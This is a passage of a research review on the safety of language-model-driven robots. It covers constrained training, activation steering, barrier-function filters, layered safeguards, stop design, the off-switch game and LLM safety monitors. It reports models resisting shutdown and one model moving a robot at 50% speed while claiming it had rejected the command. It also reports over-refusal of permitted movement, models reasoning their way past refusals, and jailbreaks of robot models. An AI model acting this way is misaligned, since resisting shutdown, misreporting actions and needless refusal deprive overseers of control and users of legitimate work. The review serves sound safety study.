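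Robot training thus makes harmful intent harder to detect, especially when a request only hints at it. The knowledge may still be present in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. The classifier may also have relied partly on vocabulary, since a count of the words in each instruction did almost as well as the classifier did on the original models. Both VLAs also had extra training on LIBERO's short commands, so the loss may come more from that narrow training than from robot data in general.

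Harmless training can also make models that still produce text less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that after language models were trained to reason about mathematics or code, they began to reason their way into helping with such requests. Adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety raised one model's refusal rate above 95%. A developer could easily add such examples to a planner's training, but the equivalent for a VLA is a recording of a robot backing away.

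### The same movement in another room

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that kept all of a chatbot's refusals would still not be safe in a kitchen. Developers can teach a chatbot to treat some requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, as dangerous wherever they come from. But a robot's instructions are mostly ordinary, and their danger depends on what is in the room. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas, the paper's senior author, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but harmful onto someone's hand. Barez, a co-author, points out in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that the tilt, the flow and the path of the kettle can be identical in both cases.

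Chatbots also have to judge context, so the contrast between them and robots is slightly overstated. A question about the lethal dose of a medicine, for example, may come from a worried parent. But in tests on robots, Chang and colleagues found that models caused harm about twice as often when only the image revealed the danger (49.7% of runs) as when the instruction did (25.2%).

Robey and colleagues recommend explicit rules in the model's prompt, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that covers safety. Barez goes further and wants protection that works even if the model is wrong, such as zones around people that the arms can't enter. A zone would keep the arm away from the toddler, but keeping the tablets off the low shelf requires something that can interpret the scene. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) presents CORE, a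 system that works out safety rules from camera images while the robot is operating and enforces them on its movements, so nobody has to write rules for each room in advance.

A robot's cameras don't show all of the context. In Karne and Balaji's example, the kitchen looks the same whether someone is giving a dog cream cheese as a treat or to make it sick. People have also tricked robots that run on language models into acting harmfully, as Li and colleagues and Robey and colleagues document.

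A robot should move differently near a toddler than near an adult, but not because of someone's ethnicity or disability. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on decisions a robot might face, such as how close to stand to a person, what facial expression to show, and how to help in a rescue or at home. The answers differed with people's identities. Models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. The models also accepted dangerous and unlawful instructions, including taking away people's mobility aids, and every model failed the safety tests.

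Those models are now old, and the tests used text rather than moving robots. More recent pointing tests by Shayegani and colleagues suggest that the problem persists when a model selects a target. A model asked which people in a picture use drugs might say that the picture gives no evidence, but draw a box around one group when asked to point. On questions that invited stereotypes, the five models refused 75.9% of the time when answering in words and 16.7% of the time when pointing.

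### Whether reasoning first helps

Developers answer that a robot which reasons in words before it acts can apply its knowledge to its movements. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that thinking through real risks makes Gemini Robotics 1.5 act more appropriately and makes its decisions easier to follow. In one example, the model watches a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies the risk of a shock and gives 3.5 seconds as the last moment to intervene. The company presents reasoning as one of several layers of protection. It also describes models that stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but warns that this feature is not a guaranteed, safety-rated system.

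Most of the measured evidence comes from Jindal and colleagues' pointing test. Models broke the robot's limits less often when they had more time to reason, and small models improved the most, although GPT models did not improve steadily as their reasoning effort rose from medium to high. Jindal and colleagues also trained an embodied reasoning model to check each object. It broke the limits even less often, and the training did not significantly affect its pointing accuracy. But the model only pointed at objects and didn't pick them up.

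When models control an arm, the benefit is less clear. Chang and colleagues asked models to write brief reasoning before each action, and the harm rate was 41.0%, against 39.5% without it. Reminding the models that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings raised refusals from 27.3% to 36.6% and reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. These results suggest that what a model reasons about matters more than whether it writes something first. However, models with adjustable reasoning ran on a low setting throughout, so longer reasoning might do more.

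A model's reasoning also has to determine its output. VisionReasoner-7B, one of the models that Shayegani and colleagues tested, writes out its reasoning before it points. On questions that invited stereotypes, it wrote reasoning in favour of refusing 64.5% of the time, but then pointed at someone in more than 99% of cases.

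## Steering the behaviour in training and while the robot runs

If a model recognises a danger and moves towards it anyway, developers can try to change its behaviour directly by penalising harm during training, altering the network's internal activity while it computes a movement, or correcting its commands before they reach the motors. They can also test the finished policy in a simulator before anyone stands next to the robot.

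### Training with a limit on harm

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a robot to increase a single number, the reward. A developer who wants the kitchen robot to clear tables without hitting things could subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but would have to guess the size of the penalty. The robot still hits things to finish faster if the penalty is too small, and learns to stand still if it is too large.

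A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two aims apart. It adds a cost cₜ for each step, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a limit *d* on the expected total:

maximise J_R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ], subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

There can be several costs, each with its own limit. The usual way to solve the problem is to combine reward and cost in a Lagrangian, in which a multiplier λ ≥ 0 acts as the price of harm:

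L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between two steps. It changes the policy to raise L, then adjusts the price, with η as the step size:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C(π) − d))

Suppose a hasty policy clears the table in 95% of runs with an average of 0.5 collisions per run, and a careful one clears it in 85% with 0.1. The developer sets only the limit on average collisions, here 0.1, and training adjusts λ, the penalty per collision. At λ = 0 the hasty policy scores higher but exceeds the limit, so λ rises. The two policies tie at λ = 0.25, and above that the careful one scores higher.

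The limit applies to an average over runs, though, which allows some odd solutions. With a limit of 0.2, the robot does best by being hasty in a quarter of its runs and careful in the rest. The average is also the same whether ten plates break in one run or one plate breaks in each of ten runs.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied constrained training to VLAs in four steps:

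1. They model the safety requirements.
2. They deliberately provoke many kinds of unsafe behaviour.
3. They constrain the policy with reinforcement learning that includes the costs.
4. They test the result with evaluations aimed at the same risks.

Provoking unsafe behaviour during training matters because rare dangers barely affect an average. If a toddler is near the table in 1% of training runs and the robot bumps into the child in half of those, the average is 0.005 collisions per run, so a limit of 0.01 would not change the policy's training. If developers place a toddler in half the runs, the average becomes 0.25 and the penalty for collisions starts to rise.

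On long tasks in which a robot moves around and handles objects, Zhang and colleagues reduced a cumulative measure of safety violations by 83.58% compared with the best earlier method. Task success rose by 3.85%, so the policy did not become safer by doing less. They also report that the safer behaviour carried over to conditions unlike those in training.

About a sixth of the cost remained, and the total doesn't show whether it came from many scrapes or a few serious accidents. Training also limits only the harms that someone has defined as costs. A robot that leaves medicine on a low shelf, where a child could reach it, incurs no cost unless a developer anticipated that danger. In a simulator, software can record every contact exactly, but a real robot needs a sensor or a judging model to detect harm, and judging models often miss setbacks.

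### Changing the network's internal activity

Another approach changes a model's internal activity without changing its trained weights, as researchers had already done with chatbots. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, extended this approach to two VLAs, π0 and OpenVLA. They linked parts of the networks' internal activity to words and found directions in that activity related to speed and to which way the robot moved. Changing the activity along these directions changed how the robot moved in the LIBERO simulator and on a real arm.

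So some of the language model's vocabulary survives robot training in a form that influences movement. But a slower arm can still hand a child a knife. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, aim at dangerous concepts themselves. They build a dictionary of concepts in advance:

1. A vision-language model goes through the VLA's training images and instructions and lists what they contain, such as a bowl, a knife or gasoline.
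2. A language model writes instructions that each involve one of these concepts. It also gives each concept a harmfulness weight *w* between 0 and 1.
3. The VLA processes the instructions for one concept, and software records the activity in the last layer before the actions. The direction in which this activity varies most becomes the concept's entry in the dictionary.

While the robot is running, software approximates the current activity *y* as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions, y ≈ Dz, with most of the coefficients *z* at or near zero. It multiplies the size of each coefficient by the concept's harmfulness and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, it shrinks the coefficients of the riskiest concepts to *z′* and rebuilds the activity:

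y′ = Dz′ + (y − Dz)

With invented numbers, a threshold of 0.5 and a rule that cuts the single riskiest concept by 80%, the calculation looks like this:

| Concept | Size of coefficient | Harmfulness | Risk | Size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Knife | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Gasoline | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The total risk is 0.64, so the software weakens "knife" and leaves the rest unchanged. Wen and colleagues prefer this to halting the robot because it disrupts the task less.

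The tests used four sets of harmful requests. Some were openly dangerous, such as putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove or a metal mug in the microwave in LIBERO's simulated kitchen. Others were jailbreaks, worded to get round a model's safeguards. The method reduced the success rate of these attacks by more than 70%, while the models kept their performance on ordinary tasks. It requires no retraining, and a person can see which concept triggered it.

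In a home, danger often lies in how things are combined. A bowl is harmless until it contains boiling soup, and a closed medicine bottle is harmless until it is next to a baby. This casts doubt on the argument for a dictionary, which is that only a small number of concepts are unsafe because physics restricts what a robot can do. A sum of separate scores also represents combinations badly. One of the sentences that Wen and colleagues use to find the direction for "gasoline" is an instruction to move the can *away* from a heater, so weakening "gasoline" could interfere with that task as much as with arson.

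The formula adds back y − Dz, so anything the dictionary doesn't cover passes through unchanged. A robot whose "knife" signal has dropped to a fifth of its original strength still moves, perhaps to carry out a more familiar task, so developers need to record what it does after the intervention as well as whether the harmful request failed.

### Correcting the commands

A run-time filter works on the commands themselves, so it doesn't depend on how the network represents anything. Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a number h(x), computed from the state *x* of the robot and its surroundings, that is zero or more when the situation is safe and negative when it isn't. To keep the robot's hand at least 0.3 metres from a toddler, the developer can use

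h = distance − 0.3

The filter allows the margin *h* to shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

Here α is a rate the developer chooses. This condition implies h(t) ≥ h(0) · e^(−αt), so a margin that starts above zero stays above zero.

For each command u_VLA from the policy, the filter looks for the closest command that meets the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

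If the policy's command already meets the filter's condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest correction needed to meet the condition. When the robot's response is linear in the command, a computer can compute this correction fast enough to check every command.

Suppose the hand is 0.7 metres from the toddler, which leaves a margin of 0.4 metres, and α is 1 per second. Moving towards a stationary toddler at speed *v* shrinks the margin at the same speed, so the condition becomes

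v ≤ 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 metres per second

When the margin is 0.4 metres, the filter caps the arm's speed towards the obstacle at 0.4 metres per second. If the VLA commands 0.6, the filter reduces it to 0.4, but a command of 0.2 goes through unchanged. At a margin of 0.1 metres, the cap is 0.1 metres per second. An arm that starts with a margin of 0.4 metres and always moves at the cap has about 15 centimetres left after one second and 2 centimetres after three. Sideways movement doesn't use up the margin, so a command for 0.6 forwards and 0.2 sideways becomes 0.4 forwards and 0.2 sideways, and the arm can still go round the obstacle.

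A VLA may compute a second of movement from one image, but the filter can check each command in that sequence against a new distance measurement. This makes the filter especially useful near a moving child.

The guarantee has conditions, however. If the toddler runs towards the arm at 1 metre per second, the arm has to satisfy v + 1 ≤ 0.4, which means backing away at 0.6 metres per second or more. An arm already against the wall can't do that, so no command meets the condition. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 10 centimetres, the real margin is 10 centimetres smaller than the calculated one. The calculation also assumes the motors follow the corrected command almost immediately.

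The filter can also make the task harder for the policy. After a correction, the next camera image shows that the arm has moved less far than the policy commanded. Few demonstrations include this situation, so the policy may make small errors that compound, and developers have to test it with the filter on.

#### The cup of coffee

The state *x* in this example consists of positions and speeds, so a mug of hot coffee and an empty mug in the same place give the same value of *h*. The filter would therefore allow the robot to tilt a full mug 31 centimetres from the toddler. It would also allow the robot to leave the mug at the edge of the table and withdraw its arm, since that only increases the distance.

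A developer could add a rule that hot drinks must stay level and a metre away from children, and the filter would enforce it just as strictly. But another system has to determine whether a drink is hot, such as CORE, which works out safety rules from camera images. The guarantee then holds only if the model interprets the image correctly. If it misses 5% of hot drinks, the filter will enforce the wrong distance for those drinks.

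### Testing in a generated world

Developers can't find out whether a robot would hurt a child by letting it try. Physical simulators avoid the danger, but somebody has to build every object in them, and people, cloth and liquids are difficult to simulate. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, ran robot policies inside a video model. They took Google's video generator Veo 2 and trained it further on robot recordings, so that it predicts what the cameras will show if the robot moves through a given series of poses. The test is a closed loop:

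1. The policy receives an instruction and images from four cameras, and outputs a chunk of movements.
2. The video model generates what the four cameras would show during those movements.
3. The generated images become the policy's next input.
4. After eight seconds of video, a person judges whether the robot succeeded.

UniPi, the system that acts out a predicted video, works in the opposite direction, because its video determines the movement.

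Choromanski and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, with eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy and five tasks. In familiar kinds of scenes, they compared 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including instructions with typing errors or in another language. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, although its success rates were lower than the real ones.

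To measure ranking errors, they took each policy and found the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator placed on the wrong side of it. They then averaged these differences over all policies. If three policies really succeed 80, 70 and 40% of the time and the simulator swaps the top two, the result is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07. If it reverses the whole order, the result is about 0.37.

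The simulator also predicted performance well in changed scenes. An image editor added new objects or backgrounds to a picture, and the researchers then built matching scenes for the real robots. For their best policy, the simulator predicted that extra toys on the table would reduce performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. Results from the real trials matched the predictions, with a ranking error of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. The videos showed how the policy failed. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the arm reached for a banana, a more familiar object.

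For the safety tests, a Gemini model filtered generated scenes, keeping those that contained a hazard, couldn't be judged from the picture or the request alone, and left something open, such as which bottle to pick up or where on the counter to put it. One request was to grab a red block quickly, and the gripper touched the hand of a person next to the block. Another was to close a laptop, and the robot closed it on a pair of scissors. The robot did the same things when the researchers set up both scenes with real props.

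This confirms that the simulator's warnings can be real. It doesn't show how many hazards the simulator misses, because the researchers recreated scenes in which it had already found one. There are several reasons to expect misses:

- The video model is weak at contact with small objects, and in one video a new object appears out of nowhere while the gripper is handling something else.
- Eight seconds is long enough for a collision but not for a toddler to find the tablets.
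- Google filtered unsafe content out of Veo's original training data, which may have left it with few accidents to learn from.
- A simulator that underestimates success may also underestimate harm. If the simulated gripper keeps fumbling the knife, the knife never reaches the child.

An accurate ranking helps a developer choose between two policies, but it doesn't show that either is safe enough to use. Showing that through real trials is slow. If a robot completed 1,600 independent trials without injuring anyone, the developer could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that it injures someone in fewer than about 1 in 530 trials. At 100 tasks a day, that rate would still allow an injury every five or six days.

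### How developers combine the layers

Google DeepMind combines several of these methods. It compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but a hazard has to get through them all. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), its model card for a VLA that runs on the robot itself, recommends an embodied reasoning model for semantic safety, low-level controllers that avoid collisions and manage balance and force, and safety mechanisms built into the particular robot's hardware.

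In the kitchen, the reasoning model might allow the VLA to move the plates but not the bread knife. The VLA would produce the movements, a controller would slow the arm near the toddler, and a circuit in the arm would activate if the force on a joint became too high. Hansen and Xu announced a benchmark that tests whether the reasoning model enforces safety constraints on a VLA and monitors the surroundings. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the benchmark also tests whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls.

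#### The safety claims for Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google DeepMind presents Gemini Robotics 2.5 as an advance in safety, dexterity and reliability. On the day of its release, the company reported 99.5% resistance to jailbreaks, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) attributes the 99.5% to a different model, Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind described as a simulation engine that helped speed up the development of 2.5. The company also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open benchmark of unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks, but EconoTimes notes that the company didn't say the 99.5% was a score on that benchmark.

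If both figures come from the same test, the failure rate fell from 18% to 0.5%, a large improvement in resisting people who try to trick a robot. This is much weaker evidence about how a robot would respond to the parent who honestly asks for the tablets to go on a low shelf. In Chang and colleagues' tests, where the requests were not disguised, Argon caused harm in 23.8% of runs. Neither result measures how the VLA itself moves.

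#### Limits on use

Google DeepMind is more cautious in its model cards than in its announcements. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transport and any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or damage to property. Users must also exercise discretion before using the models in production, commercial or public settings. The same terms applied to the previous model, ER 1.6.

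Read literally, this could rule out a robot that carries hot drinks and knives around a toddler. In its recipe for layers, the company recommends an embodied reasoning model as the semantic safeguard for its VLA, yet it tells users not to rely on such a model where safety is critical. These positions are compatible if the reasoning model is an extra precaution on a robot that would be safe enough without it, but no other layer in the recipe would detect the problem with the tablets.

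The On-Device 2 card lacks this prohibition, but its tests are narrow. Google DeepMind tracked collision rates, motion quality and robustness to unfamiliar conditions, mainly on stationary two-armed robots. The evaluation excludes the risks of robots that travel or use their whole body, so it does not cover the risks of the wheeled kitchen robot moving around.

### Whether the layers fail independently

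Layers are appealing because their failure rates multiply when they fail independently. Three layers that each miss 10% of hazards would then together miss only 0.1%. But if every layer misses the same 2% of hazards, and the layers fail independently on the rest, about 2.05% get through. Each layer still misses 10% when tested alone, so separate tests would not reveal that the stack misses about twenty times as many hazards as it would if all failures were independent.

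The multiplication also assumes that each layer could catch the hazard in the first place. In the kitchen, that is often false:

| Hazard | Reasoning model | Distance filter | Force limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm swings towards the toddler | Might react too late | Slows the arm, if it can locate the child | Limits the impact |
| The robot puts a hot mug within the toddler's reach | Can object, if it recognises the danger | No effect | No effect |
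| The robot puts tablets on a low shelf | Can object, if it recognises the danger | No effect | No effect |
| The gripper squeezes a paper cup too hard | Unlikely to detect it | No effect | Helps only if the limit suits the cup |

Constrained training could reduce any of these harms, but only if developers include the harm among those the training limits and provoke it during training. Otherwise, the reasoning model is the only part of the stack that could prevent the harm in the mug and tablet cases.

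Layers that cover the same hazard often share a weakness. The reasoning model, the VLA and the distance filter may all rely on the same cameras, in which case none of them would detect a toddler hidden behind a chair. The models also have common origins. Google DeepMind built ER 2 on a Gemini model and its on-device VLA on related Gemma models, and Choromanski and colleagues used Gemini to select the dangerous scenes for their tests. If Gemini models tend to overlook a certain kind of danger, the reasoning model may miss it in a kitchen, and Gemini may also have left it out of the tests. This shared failure is plausible, and developers could measure it by running the complete stack on the same thousand simulated hazards and recording which layers missed each one. They could then compare the number of hazards that got past every layer with the number predicted by multiplying the layers' individual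 miss rates.

A force limit such as AutoRT's comes closest to being independent of the model. It can fail if a sensor breaks, but not because a model misread a picture. However, it can take effect only once the arm is already pushing against something.

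## Stopping the robot and making it ask for help

A person can cut off a chatbot mid-sentence without doing any harm, but interrupting a robot mid-movement can be dangerous because it still has momentum and weight and may be holding something. If a walking robot loses power, it falls, and if a robot is stopped while lifting a pan, the pan may spill. It is often safer for the robot to ask a question before it starts than for someone to interrupt it later.

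### What a stop does

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on so that the machine can hold its position. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

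For an arm bolted to a factory floor, cutting the power is usually safe, because brakes lock the joints. In a kitchen, the best way to stop depends on what the robot is doing:

| The robot is | If it loses power | If it freezes in place | A safer way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | It falls | It may topple in mid-step | Put the foot down, then stand or sit |
| Holding a half-lifted pan | Its grip may loosen | It holds the pan while the battery lasts | Lower the pan onto the stove |
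| Pouring coffee | It may drop the pot | The coffee keeps pouring | Tilt the pot upright |
| Pressing someone's hand against the worktop | The brakes may keep the hand trapped | The hand stays trapped | Back away |

Most of the safer stops require power, working sensors and another second or two of movement. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026), a humanoid robot has to start sitting down within 10 seconds of its battery dropping below 15%, and then refuse to move until it has charged. The rule has to take effect early because a humanoid with an empty battery can't sit down safely.

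Stopping can also leave a hazard in place. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that an ordinary household instruction can become dangerous as the scene changes, and that the robot may then have to remove the danger and finish the job. For example, if a robot lights a burner and then freezes when a tea towel starts to smoke, the burner stays on.

### The off-switch game

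*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the kitchen robot is considering carrying a pan of soup to the table. This is worth +10 if the family wants it there, which has a probability of 0.6, and −10 otherwise. Acting without asking is worth

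0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who knows which case it is, the person allows the good action and prevents the bad one, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

In general, if U is the value of the action, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot in this position does at least as well by deferring to a rational person, and strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The benefit comes from the robot's uncertainty. If the robot were certain that the family wanted the soup, it would learn nothing from the person's decision.

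The calculation assumes that switching off costs nothing. If the person can intervene only once the pan is in the air, and stopping then spills soup worth −8, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8

That is still slightly better than acting without asking. A fully informed person would never make things worse, since they would let the robot continue whenever stopping would do more harm. But people make mistakes, and these matter more when stopping is costly:

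| The robot's choice | Stopping costs nothing | Stopping costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 2 | 2 |
| Defer to a person who is always right | 6 | 2.8 |
| Defer to a person who is wrong 10% of the time | 5 | 1.64 |

If stopping has no penalty, the robot does better to ask as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. That limit drops to about 7% when the penalty is 8. A parent who glances up from looking for a school bag could easily be wrong more often than that. If the robot asks before it touches the pan, the left-hand column applies again.

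The robot's reason to obey a stop command also depends on which goals it considers possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that a programming error can remove that reason. If developers leave out the family's real goal, the command may no longer be evidence that the robot should stop.

The game describes a robot that calculates what its actions are worth to people. A VLA trained to copy demonstrators doesn't calculate this, so the argument gives it no reason to defer to them. Developers can still use the result to decide when a robot should wait for approval, which here is before it picks up the soup.

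#### Learning from interruptions

A robot that keeps learning may also learn from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it loses reward and may learn to stay inside. They call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't change the behaviour it eventually learns. Q-learning has this property under certain conditions, including that the robot keeps exploring, because Q-learning moves its estimate of an action's value towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). This is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, even if a person prevented the robot from taking that action. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the action that actually came next, so interruptions distort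 its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change fixes this.

Robots that learn by imitating their own successful attempts don't get this protection automatically. Suppose a parent interrupts 30% of the robot's attempts while in the room, and none while away. If developers count interrupted attempts as failures, each round of training multiplies the odds that the robot works while the parent is away by 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so the odds roughly double in two rounds. Leaving interrupted attempts out of the training data has the same effect, because the remaining data contain too few attempts with the parent present.

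#### Models that act against a shutdown

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown. In the paper's simulations, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this rarer but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined similar behaviour in a software test and attributed it to unclear instructions about which goal took priority. Unclear instructions may not explain every case, because *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown in software tests even when explicitly told not to.

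A model could behave this way because it prioritizes finishing the task, even if it has no drive to survive. In either case, the signal from a stop button should go directly to the motor controllers, so the model can't delay or block it.

### Reaction time and distance

A stop can come too late even if nothing resists it. In their benchmark of household hazards, Chang and colleagues count a run as harmful if the harm occurred at any step, even if the model stopped or refused afterwards.

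Industrial safety standards deal with delay by requiring a minimum distance between a moving robot and a person. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people, sets out the calculation, and the revised robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 incorporated its requirements in 2025. At constant speeds, the distance is

S = v_h · (T_r + T_s) + v_r · T_r + B + C + Z

where

- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, which the standard takes to be 1.6 metres per second unless a system measures it;
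- T_r is the reaction time, from the person's approach to the start of braking;
- T_s is the time the robot takes to stop once it starts braking;
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person;
- B is the robot's braking distance;
- C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the protected area before the sensor detects it;
- Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

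A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.16 metres before the robot starts braking if the delay is 0.1 seconds, and 2.4 metres if it is 1.5 seconds.

Bajrami and colleagues measured how long language models took to respond to commands when they controlled a robot through function calls. The median was 1.26 seconds for a small model running on a local graphics card, and between 4.4 and 5.9 seconds for three models in the cloud. Suppose the kitchen robot's arm moves at 0.5 metres per second and needs 0.3 seconds and 7.5 centimetres to stop, and that C and Z add up to 20 centimetres. The required distances are then:

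| Reaction time | Distance the person walks before braking | Required separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.16 m | 0.97 m |
| 1.26 seconds | 2.0 m | 3.4 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 2.4 m | 3.9 m |
| 4.4 seconds | 7.0 m | 10.0 m |

With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the robot couldn't move while anyone was in an ordinary kitchen. Slowing the arm would hardly help, because most of the required separation comes from the person's movement. A safety calculation also has to use the longest delay, not the typical one. One of the cloud models had a median delay of 4.4 seconds but took more than 13 seconds for one command in twenty, a delay that would require a separation of over 28 metres.

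These times cover whole commands, often with several function calls, so a model that only looked for people would be faster. It would still have to wait for an image, and Gemini Robotics ER 2 receives at most one a second. A person who steps into view just after one image can walk 1.6 metres before the next. Half a second of computation would bring the delay to 1.5 seconds.

The standards also allow a robot to work closer to people if it is too weak and slow for a collision to injure them. That suits a small kitchen better, but a weak, slow arm can still cut someone with a bread knife or spill hot coffee on them.

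### Language models as safety monitors

Bajrami and colleagues also tested whether language models reliably enforce simple safety rules. They gave four models five rules, each with an exact trigger. For example, the robot must stop if a person is within 0.5 metres or the camera disconnects, and may move at no more than 30% of full speed if a person is within 1 metre. The models then received 100 commands per session, along with simulated sensor readings. Some of the commands asked them to ignore a rule. In half of the sessions, software replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary. Each model broke the rules this many times in 500 commands:

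| Model | With the full conversation | With older parts summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
| qwen3:8b, run locally | 156 | 51 |

In one case, a person was 0.6 metres away and GPT-4o-mini moved the robot at 50% speed but wrote that it had rejected the command. These are small models from earlier generations, and current ones would probably break fewer rules. However, the best of them also tended to be too cautious. When someone 0.5 to 1 metre away asked for fast movement, the right response was to move at 30% speed. With the full conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in an average of only 1.8 of 17 such cases per session and mostly refused to move. In a simulator, a larger local model, qwen3:30b, broke no rules but refused 62% of commands.

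A model can get stuck while stopping. In an early run, Gemini 2.5 Flash called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its response, which left the robot unresponsive. Bajrami and colleagues therefore recommend a watchdog, a simple separate program that limits how long the model can keep making calls. They also recommend that fixed software enforce all rules with clear thresholds, and that language models handle only judgements such as not handing over a tool blade-first.

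A large, slow model can still help to prevent collisions if it works early. Before the robot lifts a mug, the model can determine that the coffee is hot and set a wider zone around people. A run-time filter, such as one based on a barrier function, then enforces that zone at every command. The model could also approve movement for two seconds at a time. If the next approval didn't arrive, the controller would carry out a prepared stop, such as lowering the mug onto the table. This protects against a model that hangs, but not against one that approves the wrong movement.

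#### Halting near people

Google DeepMind uses its embodied reasoning model, ER 2, to plan and to detect people. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. It does this by calling a safety function. Parada says that stopping safely when someone comes too close is a key requirement in the standards for collaborative robots.

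But the standards also require such a function to be dependable. Google DeepMind warned that a similar feature of Gemini Robotics 1.5 was not guaranteed to be safety-rated, and its model card for ER 2 rules out safety-critical uses.

A safety rating limits how often a protective function may fail dangerously. Under ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, the level commonly required for industrial robots allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a developer would have to run the robot for about 3 million hours, or 340 years, without such a failure. Safety equipment manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of simple, often duplicated parts. This calculation doesn't cover the errors of a large neural network, which can misread a scene even when every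 part works.

ER 2's halting is therefore useful as an extra precaution. ER 2 might detect that a toddler is about to run round the table before a distance sensor registers anything, but a rated sensor and controller still have to be able to stop the robot without it.

### Asking before acting

A vision-language-action model (VLA) that outputs only movements can't ask a question, so a planner that works in words has to do it. Chang and colleagues count such a VLA as having declined an instruction if its gripper stays within 3 centimetres of its starting position and touches nothing. A model that froze because it couldn't interpret the image would meet the same test, and the user couldn't tell whether the robot had declined or malfunctioned.

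The robot can't ask about everything. An adult clears the breakfast table in three minutes, so a parent who had to answer a question about each object might as well clear it themselves. In the off-switch game, asking before starting raises the value from 2 to 6, so a question is worthwhile only if the interruption reduces that value for the family by less than 4.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give a planner a rule for when to ask:

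1. The language model lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability.
2. Developers collect example situations in which they know the right step, and find a threshold that the right step's probability reached in slightly more than 90% of them.
3. In a new situation, the robot keeps every step whose probability reaches the threshold.
4. If one step remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

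Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to leaving the toast on the table, 0.35 to throwing it away and 0.10 to putting it in the fridge. Two steps reach the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If leaving the toast had a probability of 0.85, the robot would leave it without asking.

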